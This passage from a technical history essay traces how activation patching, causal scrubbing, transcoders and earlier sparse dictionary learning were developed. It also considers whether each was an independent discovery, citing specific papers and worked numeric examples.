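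| Method | Source of the new activation | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis (April 2020) | The same prompt with one word changed | Separates the effect that passes through a component from the effect that goes around it |
| Interchange interventions (April 2020) | Another example of the same task | Tests what a location represents, and from 2021 compares the network with an explicit algorithm |
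| Causal tracing (February 2022) | A clean run of the same prompt | Needs no second prompt, because noise does the corrupting |
| Causal scrubbing (2022) | Inputs that leave the hypothesis's values unchanged | Tests the parts a hypothesis leaves out along with the parts it includes |

Geiger's group also used the operation in training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions to push a network towards an algorithm the researcher has chosen. However, uses like this probably depended more on what each group wanted than on what its method allowed. Erik Jenner and his co-authors compared several of the methods in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and attribute the differences in use mostly to historical accident. They argue that any of these methods could test explanations, search for them or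 build them into a network.

Their comparison covers the Geiger group's method, causal scrubbing, and Jenner's own framework, locally consistent abstractions. It shows that the methods can give different results for the same explanation. For example, causal scrubbing always accepts the hypothesis that every component matters and passes on everything it receives, which explains almost nothing about how a network works. It does so because the hypothesis leaves no activation that the algorithm may replace. The other methods can reject it. Causal scrubbing also compares average outputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

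The Geiger group's method compares only the final outputs of the network and the algorithm, so it can accept an algorithm with invented intermediate steps, as long as those steps never affect the answer. Jenner's framework checks each step against the next, so it would detect the invented steps. But if a network contains two copies of a circuit and averages their results, Jenner's framework will often accept an explanation that includes only one copy, which the other methods would reject.

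Researchers therefore discovered the shared operation more than once. But the complete tests that use it differ, so a researcher who had only one of them would sometimes draw a different conclusion about a network.

### Who knew of whom

The oldest version of the idea comes from medical statistics. A drug might lower the risk of a stroke partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a variable through which the drug has some of its effect. The indirect effect is how much the risk would change if patients did not take the drug but had the blood pressure it would have given them. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined effects of this kind in 1992, and Judea Pearl gave a general account of them in 2001.

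Nobody can put a real patient under one condition while setting a mediator to the value it would have had under another, so statisticians have to estimate the effect from other data and rely on assumptions. Activation patching performs this intervention directly, because a researcher can run a neural network under both conditions and set the mediator to any value. Geiger and colleagues make this point about networks in their 2021 paper, describing them as "completely closed and controlled systems".

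Vig and colleagues took this route deliberately, citing both earlier works and using Pearl's definitions of direct and indirect effects. The first version of Geiger, Richardson and Potts's paper cites neither Pearl nor Vig and colleagues. It starts from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that human thought is modular, and presents replacing activations as a way to test whether a network is modular too. The two papers came out in the same month, with different arguments, tasks and models, so it is very unlikely that either team got the idea from the other. This is a much clearer case of nearly simultaneous independent discovery than the two sparse autoencoder papers.

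Both teams were dissatisfied with probes, and both used trained models from the same free software library. Neither team was the first to alter a network's internal activations. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues list studies from 2018 onwards that had done so for particular tasks. They name only two other groups that had built a general method on such interventions, one of them Vig and colleagues. The Geiger group therefore knew about the overlap within 14 months, but the terms used in the two lines of work stayed different.

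Causal tracing was not an independent discovery. Yonatan Belinkov, a computer scientist at the Technion, co-authored both Vig and colleagues' paper on causal mediation analysis and Meng and colleagues' paper on causal tracing. Later researchers have also seen the two methods as essentially the same. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), for example, describes causal tracing as causal mediation analysis applied to a transformer's internal states. Causal tracing corrupted the input in a new way and had a new purpose, but its main idea came directly from the earlier project.

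Causal scrubbing is harder to classify. Jenner and his co-authors write that the Geiger group, Redwood and Jenner had "mostly independently" developed similar answers to the question of what makes an explanation correct. They thank Atticus Geiger and Lawrence Chan, first author on the causal scrubbing work, for discussions and feedback, so people from both sides had a chance to object. But "mostly" allows for some influence, and they do not say when Redwood's researchers learned of the earlier papers. The Geiger group had published interchange interventions more than two years before causal scrubbing appeared. If Redwood did reach the shared operation on its own, that part of its work was a rediscovery rather than a near-tie. Either way, its method of choosing replacement inputs was new.

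### Two research communities

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace much of the confusion to a split between two groups of researchers. The older group came from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for handling human language. By 2016 this group was publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. They started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL, the field's main conference, gave their subject its own track in 2020.

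Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image-recognition networks. He used it to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. His approach differed substantially from earlier work in computer vision. But when Olah and others moved to language models in 2021, they entered a field where people were already studying neurons, attention heads and causal interventions.

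Many of the newcomers were worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and few had a background in NLP. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, in case the results helped others build more dangerous systems. As a result, many NLP researchers did not know the newcomers' community existed. The newcomers could also easily miss the older work, since the reading lists in popular tutorials often began with work from 2021 or 2022.

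Saphra and Wiegreffe's clearest example of misplaced credit is activation patching. In a widely read 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda attributed the technique to Meng and colleagues' ROME paper, though he classed the technique as mechanistic and the paper as not. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig's and Geiger's groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Readers who relied on the guide would have dated patching about two years too late and missed both groups that had developed it.

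Saphra and Wiegreffe's other evidence of rediscovery is mostly complaints on social media. One researcher joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov wrote that a prominent paper did not engage with about five years of earlier work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe add that this work included direct precedents and better baselines. These posts show that the frustration was widespread, but they are weaker evidence about any particular case, because a paper that omits a citation may have repeated old work or only described its background badly. Saphra and Wiegreffe also come from the older community, although they thank Olah and Nanda for comments on their account.

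Separate venues cannot fully explain the history of patching. The two teams of April 2020 both worked in NLP, and they probably missed each other only because they finished at almost the same time. That December, a version of Vig and colleagues' work titled *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020) appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest general machine learning conferences, which AI safety researchers also follow. Where people published probably mattered less than how newcomers learned the subject. Someone who learned it from a guide that credited the ROME paper had little reason to search for studies of gender bias or logical inference whose titles did not mention patching.

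The newer community also added to the earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit it with much of the field's recent growth and popularity. It brought money, students and the more ambitious aim of reverse-engineering the algorithms inside a network. Some of its results also went further than earlier ones. For example, NLP researchers had described what individual attention heads do, while Anthropic's work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern.

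The 2020 teams published activation patching first, but a researcher who learned it from the ROME paper or from Redwood might not have used it that year otherwise. The later groups' impact may therefore have come more from spreading the technique than from inventing it. It is hard to say how large that impact was, because interest in language models was rising quickly and anyone who looked could have found the 2020 papers.

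### One theory and a new problem

The different lines of work now have a common mathematical description. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat a simple algorithm as an explanation of a network if changes to the algorithm and matching changes to the network have matching effects. They describe mediation analysis, causal tracing, causal scrubbing and several other methods in these terms. In mediation analysis, for example, the algorithm is a chain in which the input affects a mediator and the mediator affects the output. The chain is correct only if the mediator's indirect effect equals the total effect. In the Louvre example, the patched activation restored 3 of the 4 lost points, so at least some of the effect must have taken another route.

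The unification also shows where the methods differ. Causal tracing adds noise to activations, so Geiger and colleagues group it with ablations, which disable or degrade part of a network. Causal scrubbing fits the theory less directly than interchange interventions do, because it uses its high-level hypothesis only to choose replacement inputs and never changes the hypothesis.

The names had become confusing. Some researchers used "activation patching" only for values copied from another input, while others included zeros, averages or arbitrary changes. Geiger and colleagues propose keeping "activation patch" as the broad term and using "interchange intervention" when the values come from another input. Their group had worked on causal abstraction since 2021, so it is unsurprising that they chose it as the common language for describing these methods. Jenner, who had developed a rival framework,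 also thought causal abstraction was a promising way to unify the methods, but he saw room for several perspectives.

A shared theory does not guarantee that the measurements mean what researchers take them to mean. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, went back to the statistics of mediation and found that noising and denoising measure different quantities. Suppose that in the Louvre example the researcher also patches in the other direction, and the corrupted activation lowers the clean score only from 3 to 2.5. Denoising gave the component an effect of 2 − (−1) = 3 points, but noising gives it only 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The gap is the interaction effect:

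noising effect = denoising effect + interaction, or 0.5 = 3 + (−2.5).

A backup component could produce numbers like these. In the clean run, the backup still has the right information and can take over when the first component fails, so the damage is small. In the corrupted run, the backup has the wrong information too, so restoring the first component helps a lot.

Interactions are hard to avoid because the residual stream carries information around every component. Patching changes what one component adds to the stream but leaves the rest as it was, and later layers then combine the two. If those layers were linear, the interaction would be zero. In real models they are nonlinear, so a component's effect can depend on the rest of the stream.

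To see how much this matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both measures and correlated the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. On a grammar task whose paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On a task where the model has to name the person receiving something, it was as low as 0.15 in a medium-sized GPT-2. The paired prompts in that task differed much more, and larger differences generally leave more room for interaction.

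Vig and colleagues assumed in 2020 that there was no interaction. They found that the two measures nearly agreed in one of their datasets, and the 2026 analysis explains that this happened because they had changed only "she" to "he".

Switching to denoising removes the interaction from the estimate, but it can give a near-zero score to heads that matter only when other heads are active. In the small GPT-2, this happened to heads that earlier researchers had identified as part of the mechanism for naming the recipient. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a warning that a component's importance depends on its context.

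Much of the relevant mathematics was older than patching. Statisticians described the problem of routes around a mediator in 2005, and Tyler VanderWeele separated out the interaction in 2013. Interpretability researchers adopted the indirect effect in 2020 but rarely questioned the assumptions behind it for the next six years.

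## Were transcoders discovered independently?

Transcoders are meant to explain how an MLP computes its output. Activation patching can show that the output matters, and a sparse autoencoder can list the features in it, but neither explains the computation. Several people tried the idea of transcoders in the months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda then turned it into a tested method in the spring of 2024.

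### How a transcoder works

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder. But an autoencoder tries to rebuild its own input, whereas a transcoder reads the numbers going into an MLP and tries to produce the numbers coming out. The L1 penalty stays the same, so only the first term of the loss is new:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is the MLP's input, MLP(x) is its output, ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of that output, and c is the list of feature coefficients. In the smallest GPT-2 model, Dunefsky and his co-authors used more than 23,000 features to approximate an MLP with 3,072 neurons.

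A researcher can put the trained transcoder in the MLP's place and ask how much a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later one. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the early feature writes along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the later feature's encoder has the weights (0.5, 0.25). For each unit of the early feature's activation, the later feature receives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the early feature has an activation of 3, it contributes

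3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

On another text its activation might be 1, and it would contribute 0.5. The activation depends on the text, but the link of 0.5 is a product of trained weights, so it stays the same.

This split applies to the later feature's summed input, before its ReLU. If everything else feeding into the later feature adds up to −0.7, an early activation of 3 gives 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. An early activation of 1 gives 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into zero. Information that moves between tokens also depends on the attention layers. Researchers usually fix the attention pattern at its values on the text they are studying, and do the same with the normalisation steps.

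Autoencoder features on either side of an ordinary MLP have no such fixed links. Each feature typically involves thousands of neurons, and a neuron's response to one feature depends on how active the other features are. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(u − 2), where u is the combined input from the features, its output stays at 0 when u rises from 0 to 1 but increases by 1 when u rises from 2 to 3. A transcoder contains ReLUs too, but only a few of its features are active at once, and people can usually say what each one represents. A researcher can therefore work out what each feature means and look for the features that activated it.

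### The first versions

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published their work on transcoders as a forum post in April 2024 and a paper in June. They acknowledged that two other groups, Templeton et al. and Li et al., had proposed transcoders, but wrote that neither had explored them. This understates the earlier work, since both groups had trained some transcoders.

Max Li had suggested the idea to Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller, who were building tools for training autoencoders. Marks and Mueller (2023) called their version an "MLP stretcher" in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. They reasoned that a model's features might be the neurons of a sufficiently large model, so they trained a wider, sparse network to imitate each MLP. The results "seemed decent", but they decided not to pursue the idea and asked anyone who did to get in touch. They described this work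 in a few sentences near the end of a post about something else. The post was public by 21 December 2023, when another researcher linked to it.

The other citation is to a short note in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), by Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah. They had tried three ways of predicting later activations from earlier ones:

- from just before the nonlinear function inside an MLP to just after it
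- from the residual stream before an MLP to the MLP's output, which is the design later called a transcoder
- from the residual stream before an attention layer to that layer's output

Both MLP versions produced interpretable features, although the Anthropic researchers could not yet tell whether these were better or worse than an ordinary autoencoder's. The attention version was at a very early stage. The researchers also identified the method's main advantage, which is that the weights on both sides connect directly to the residual stream, making it much easier to trace how features affect one another. But they published no measurements, and they asked readers to treat the whole issue like preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

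Slava Chalnev tried the same design in *Sparse MLP Distillation*, using code adapted from Nanda's replication of the October 2023 paper. Chalnev reasoned that two MLPs with the same inputs and outputs probably use the same features. The sparse network imitated the second MLP of a two-layer model trained on simple children's stories, and had four times as many neurons as that MLP.

Chalnev concluded that the approach was worse than an autoencoder at extracting interpretable features. About 29% of the sparse network's neurons had learned to copy a neuron in the original MLP, along with its several meanings. Chalnev rated the first 50 neurons for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 4 and did the same for an autoencoder's features. The copies averaged 1.2, the other neurons 2.8 and the autoencoder's features 3.2. The sparse network's reconstruction error was about three times the autoencoder's.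 Raising the L1 penalty did not seem to help, because more neurons died and the error grew.

One reader, Noa Nabeshima, disagreed, having already trained sparse MLPs on a four-layer model of the same kind and gone back to them after seeing the post. With a strong enough penalty, the copied neurons almost disappeared, and nearly all the remaining active neurons seemed interpretable. The replacements preserved 81% to 96% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, depending on the layer. Nabeshima thought Chalnev probably just needed a higher penalty, but warned that neurons in models trained on such simple stories might be unusually easy to interpret.

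Other people worked on the same problem without using a transcoder. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* trained autoencoders before and after an MLP in Pythia-70M, then learned a sparse set of connections between the two sets of features. It found that a linear function could predict many of the later features from the earlier ones, even though the MLP is nonlinear.

The early transcoders were probably developed independently. Marks and Mueller were following up a suggestion about larger models, Chalnev wanted features specific to what an MLP computes, and the Anthropic team emphasised tracing connections. Chalnev mentions no earlier version, and Nabeshima had trained sparse MLPs before reading Chalnev's post. However, they all knew the October 2023 paper or its replication. The Anthropic team wrote the paper, Marks and Mueller followed its training method, and Nabeshima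 compared results with it. Anyone with code for a sparse autoencoder could make a transcoder by changing the target in the loss, so it is not surprising that several people had the idea.

### The 2024 evaluation

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda knew about the versions by Marks and Anthropic, and thanked two Anthropic researchers for discussions, including Batson, who had co-written the January note. They had heard the word "transcoder" at MATS, the training programme where they did the work, and did not know who had coined it. Nanda suggested using transcoders to reverse-engineer features, Dunefsky worked out the mathematics and ran the case studies, and Chlenski trained a transcoder for each of the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 model.

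They had expected transcoders to perform worse than autoencoders, because a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's computation, while an autoencoder receives the activations it is trying to rebuild. The team trained eight of each at layer 8, with different L1 penalties. For a given number of active features, the transcoders preserved the model's predictions about as well as the autoencoders did, or slightly better. Chalnev had found the opposite in a smaller model. The two experiments used different models and penalties, so comparing them does not show what went wrong in the earlier one, though Nabeshima's results suggest that the penalty was at least part of the problem.

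Replacing one MLP was much easier than replacing them all. With transcoders in all 12 layers, the model's loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, and its perplexity from about 36 to 69. Leaving the first and last MLPs in place reduced the loss to 4.06.

The team also tested whether the links between features could reveal what a feature does. In a "blind" case study, they tried to explain a layer-8 feature without looking at the text that activated it. Tracing its connections back to layer 0 on one input, they found that the current token was a semicolon, the token before it was a year, and the tokens before that included a surname and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at the text, the strongest examples were semicolons in such citations, though weaker ones included semicolons in other bracketed phrases. In another blind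 study, which they also published, they failed to identify a feature that responded to economic statistics.

For the June paper, the team trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Without knowing which method had produced each feature, they judged 41 of 50 features from a transcoder interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from an autoencoder. A difference of three could easily be due to chance in samples this small, so the result supports the claim that transcoder features are about as interpretable as autoencoder features, but not that they are more interpretable. The team also used transcoders to study how the smallest GPT-2 completes a span of years, where the second year has to be later than the first, and found details that earlier work had missed.

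The fixed links were only a rough guide to which connections matter in practice. For one later feature, the team compared the ten earlier features with the largest fixed links to the ten that contributed most on real text, and six were on both lists. For another later feature, only three were. A large link has little effect if the earlier feature is rarely active, so researchers usually need the varying part of the calculation too.

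### A second team in May

Between the April post and the June paper, Ge, Zhu and colleagues at Fudan University in China published a very similar method in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). They used the same loss and made the same argument about fixed links, which they called edge invariance. They replaced the MLPs of the smallest GPT-2 with transcoders, used autoencoders for the attention layers, and traced which features contributed to a chosen output.

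One of their examples, a feature that is active inside square brackets, shows how positive and negative links combine. On the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an earlier feature for opening brackets supplied 104% of the activation of the inside-brackets feature at the 1s and 314% at the 3. These figures can exceed 100% because other features subtract from the total. At the 3, one of the two brackets has already closed, and a feature for closing brackets cancels much of the activation.

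Ge and colleagues also developed a faster way to reduce such a network of features to its important parts. Earlier methods calculated every feature's contribution to the output and then removed those that contributed little. Their method works backwards through the model and drops a feature as soon as its contribution turns out to be small, so later steps don't count effects that pass through it. On 20 examples of the recipient-naming task, this preserved more of the model's output for a given number of features.

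It is unclear how independent this group was. In the July 2024 version of their paper, Ge and colleagues call transcoders a new method they developed. But they also use the name "transcoder", which two groups are unlikely to have invented separately. They had probably heard of the other work by July, though they may have developed the method before adopting the name. Even if the April post inspired them, they must already have been close to the same result, since they published a complete system for tracing features only weeks later.

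### Skip and cross-layer transcoders

In January 2025, researchers at EleutherAI added a direct path from a transcoder's input to its output:

ŷ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + … + Sx,

where S is a matrix learned during training and the other terms are the usual weighted sum of feature directions. Part of what an MLP does is close to a linear function of its input, and S can reproduce this part without using any features. These skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error, and their features were just as interpretable. The same researchers found that transcoder features scored clearly higher than autoencoder features on automatic tests of interpretability, a stronger result than the 2024 comparison of 41 with 38. They credited Dunefsky and his co-authors with the first rigorous evaluation of the method.

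Two months later, Anthropic made a larger change in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which used cross-layer transcoders. Chalnev had pointed out that studying one MLP at a time would miss any feature spread over several MLPs in a row, but had seen no clear way to solve this with sparse imitation. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The reconstruction of the third MLP's output, for example, adds up contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3. If several MLPs strengthen the same signal, one feature can represent the whole process, whereas separate transcoders might need a near-copy in each layer.

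The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the largest one replaced all the MLPs in the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To study a prompt, the researchers add the remaining error back at each layer, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, and draw a graph of the features that led to that output. For instance, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG", and the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters.

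A replacement that gives the right output may still work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model. The effects were mostly in the direction the graphs predicted, but the predictions were much less accurate for layers far from the change. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the model copied "Sally" from the earlier mention, but not how it found the right place to copy from.

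Later in 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described a preliminary alternative to transcoders, meant for computations that a transcoder might need too many features to represent. When they published it, they learned of another group's very similar design, called Mixture of Decoders, and added a comparison to their post. This looks like another nearly simultaneous discovery, in work that builds directly on transcoders.

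### What kind of multiple was it?

Marks and Mueller, the Anthropic team, Chalnev and Nabeshima all trained versions of a transcoder within a few months of one another, apparently for their own reasons. They drew on the same recent work, but there is no sign that any of them took the idea from another. The case for independence is stronger here than for the decision to use sparse autoencoders, because Bricken had read the Conjecture report before joining Anthropic.

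Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda did not develop the idea independently, since they knew of two earlier versions and had talked to one of Anthropic's authors. They contributed by testing whether transcoders were good enough to use. Earlier researchers had moved on, reached a negative result or been unable to tell whether transcoders worked well enough. None had published a careful comparison on a standard language model, a detailed method for tracing features and a set of downloadable trained transcoders. Someone deciding whether to use transcoders in early 2024 would have found a few encouraging remarks and one discouraging experiment.

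Dunefsky and his co-authors appear to have been the first to publish a full development of transcoders, but they were not the only people working on one. Ge and colleagues had a similar method for tracing features by May, and a reader of the April post commented that their own group had been planning to train sparse MLPs that week. All four people who wrote Anthropic's January note also co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, so Anthropic's interest probably continued in the 14 months between them, but it is not known how far its unpublished work had got by April 2024. *Circuit Tracing* describes the core of its method for building graphs as essentially that of Dunefsky and his co-authors, and names Ge and colleagues' work as equally close. It also attributes the general approach to a 2021 Anthropic paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which discussed how to extend this kind of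 tracing to MLPs before anyone had a sparse replacement for them.

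## What earlier work made these results ripe?

Both 2023 teams were working on a problem that Anthropic had described in September 2022, and transcoders were developed from their solution. Most of the mathematics was much older, and another group had already applied it to a language model in 2021. How well the upstream reading explains the near-ties therefore depends on how much Anthropic's description of the problem contributed, and on whether someone else would soon have described it.

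### The problem Anthropic set out

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when superposition occurs. Each network had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and recover it. Because the researchers had made up the features, they could see exactly how the network stored each one. They varied how rarely the features were active and how much each one counted in the loss.

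In one experiment, the network had only two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were always active, it gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and ignored the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

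A simplified case shows why rarity matters. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, and each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Missing the first feature costs 1 and missing the second costs v. If the network stores only the first, it misses the second whenever that one is active, so the average loss is pv. It could instead store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, and use a ReLU to read each in its own direction. This works unless both features are active, when they cancel and the network misses both, so the average loss is p²(1 + v). Superposition is better when

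p²(1 + v) < pv, or p < v/(1 + v).

If the features are equally important (v = 1), superposition is the best arrangement when each is active less than half the time. If the second feature is only a quarter as important as the first, the threshold falls to one fifth. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the threshold, and Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes in the networks they trained.

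"Toy Models of Superposition" also found that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. In one test, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons.

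Superposition was not a new idea, as the paper acknowledges. Chris Olah and others had proposed it in 2020 to explain polysemantic neurons. However, Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had clearly shown it happening in a neural network. They also gave a reason to care about it. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that the model would never do certain harmful things, such as deliberately deceive people. Superposition makes such a list hard to produce, and the paper describes three ways to deal with it:

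1. Train models that do not use superposition.
2. Take an ordinary model and find the hidden feature directions afterwards.
3. Train a model with less superposition, then look for the directions that remain hidden.

Elhage and colleagues called the second option a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem but expected it to be a major engineering challenge. For a large model, it might mean starting with a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and looking for a thousand times as many features as neurons. They thought all three options would be very difficult for large language models.

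Anthropic worked on all three. Bricken and colleagues write that training models without superposition at first seemed the cleanest approach, and they spent a significant amount of time on it. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings. By May 2023, Anthropic was concentrating on the second option.

Cunningham and colleagues started from the same hypothesis and cited the same hope of listing all of a model's features. They say the December 2022 report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge motivated their work. Bricken and colleagues also trace this line of research back to *Toy Models of Superposition*. *Toy Models* can therefore explain why two groups were working on the same problem in 2023. It explains less well why both chose sparse autoencoders, since it left the method open and Anthropic itself spent months on an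 alternative.

### Sparse coding before 2022

The second option looked standard because researchers in other fields had been solving problems like it for decades. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs from a few entries in a learned dictionary. The entries became short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. In 1997, they extended the method to dictionaries with more entries than the input has dimensions, the case that matters for superposition. The 2022 and 2023 papers cite the 1997 work.

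Mathematicians then worked out when such a recovery is possible. Compressed sensing, which David Donoho named in a 2006 paper, reconstructs a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If k of n numbers are nonzero, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to k log(n/k). With 10,000 features of which 10 are active, k log(n/k) is about 69, so a modest multiple of 69 dimensions could be enough, instead of 10,000.

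Sparse autoencoders also predate their use on language models. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on what they are useful for, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng used one with an L1 penalty in 2011. Early versions took images as input and learned features such as edges.

Language researchers took up these methods when word vectors became popular in the 2010s. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. The individual numbers rarely have a meaning people can recognise. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui et al., 2015) used sparse coding to turn these vectors into longer ones in which most entries are zero.

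Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied words with several meanings. "Tie" can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that the vector for such a word is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its separate senses would have, with weights that depend on how common each sense is. If a word has one sense 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, then

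v(word) ≈ 0.7 v(sense 1) + 0.3 v(sense 2).

They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into single artificial words and training new vectors. With 1,000 merged pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.91 for GloVe, a widely used type of word vector.

In ordinary text, nobody knows the vectors for a word's separate senses, and its vector can be split up in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore used sparse coding to learn a single set of about 2,000 directions for all words. A direction for clothing, for instance, could contribute to "tie", "shoe" and "jacket". They described the senses as lying in "linear superposition", more than six years before Anthropic's paper.

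*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) is the closest match to the 2023 method. It trained a sparse autoencoder to turn 300-number word vectors into 1,000 features. To test whether people could make sense of a feature, it mixed the four words that activated the feature most with an unrelated word and asked people to pick out the unrelated one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 23% of the time for the original GloVe vectors and 68% for the new features. For word2vec, another common type of vector, accuracy rose from 26% to 75%.

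This older work did not provide a complete method for language models. Subramanian and colleagues found that an L1 penalty did worse than their own penalty, which pushed each feature's activity towards either 0 or 1. Someone who followed their example in 2022 would have avoided the penalty that both 2023 teams used. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite theoretical results that favour the L1 penalty. The artificial-data experiment of December 2022 was useful partly because the existing literature disagreed about the L1 penalty.

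### Dictionary learning on a transformer in 2021

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended dictionary learning from fixed word vectors to the activations of a language model, which change with the context. The team came from Facebook AI Research, UC Berkeley and New York University, and included Olshausen and Yann LeCun.

They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers and 768 numbers in its residual stream. Since each layer adds to the stream, a feature from an early layer should still be present later, so they learned one dictionary for all the layers together. Their loss had the same two parts as the loss of the 2023 autoencoders. The main difference was that their method had no encoder. Instead, an optimisation algorithm searched for the best coefficients for each input, which could take 1,000 steps. They then held the coefficients fixed,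 adjusted the dictionary and repeated the process.

Many of the features had clear meanings. One responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the building". At the bottom of the model, the examples that activated it most strongly also included left hands and left wings, but by layer 4 they were all verbs. A simple classifier using only this feature's activity could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech.

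Other features appeared only in later layers. One responded to unit conversions, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples were unit conversions at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% were at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another responded to passages that repeated themselves, whatever their subject. The team also tested a feature that responded to strings of adjectives by rewriting a sentence that activated it. The feature's activity was 9.5 on the original sentence, 9.2 with different adjectives, 5.3 with most of the adjectives hidden, and 0 on an unrelated sentence.

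All this is close to what the 2023 papers did, though accounts differ on the size of the dictionary. Yun and colleagues write that such a dictionary typically has more entries than the input has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues describe the one learned in the 2021 study as undercomplete, meaning that it had fewer. If Bricken and colleagues are right, the 2021 study could find understandable directions but could not have recovered a full set of features from superposition.

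### Why so few people followed it up

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that only a limited number of earlier works had learned sparse dictionaries from trained models, and they named two, the 2021 paper and the December 2022 report. Any explanation of why the 2021 paper attracted so little follow-up is partly guesswork, but it had at least three disadvantages.

Yun and colleagues presented dictionary learning as a visualisation tool that could supplement probes. They showed many interesting features, but they did not describe a large unsolved problem that the method might solve or say how to judge progress, so a reader could accept every result without seeing an obvious next experiment.

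Their evidence also came from the texts that activated each feature. Unlike both 2023 teams, they did not change a feature inside the model to see how this affected its predictions. By 2021, language researchers had reason to want this kind of test. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that enthusiasm for analysing word vectors had been short-lived. Critics had pointed out that interesting properties of the vectors did not always matter to the models that used them, and that the vectors' geometry depended heavily on how common each word was. Sceptics may have thought the same criticisms applied to a dictionary of BERT's activations.

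Finally, the people most interested in superposition may not have known about Yun and colleagues' paper, which first appeared in March 2021. The 57 references in *Toy Models of Superposition* include Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper but not Yun and colleagues'. In May 2023, Anthropic listed the work among other groups' progress on superposition "in the last few months", which suggests that its interpretability team had noticed it only recently. Bricken, a former collaborator of Olshausen's, may have told the team about it.

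The biggest disadvantage of Yun and colleagues' work was probably its framing. The paper was not obscure, since LeCun was a co-author, and the language researchers who knew about it could have extended it at any time.

### What changed between 2021 and 2023

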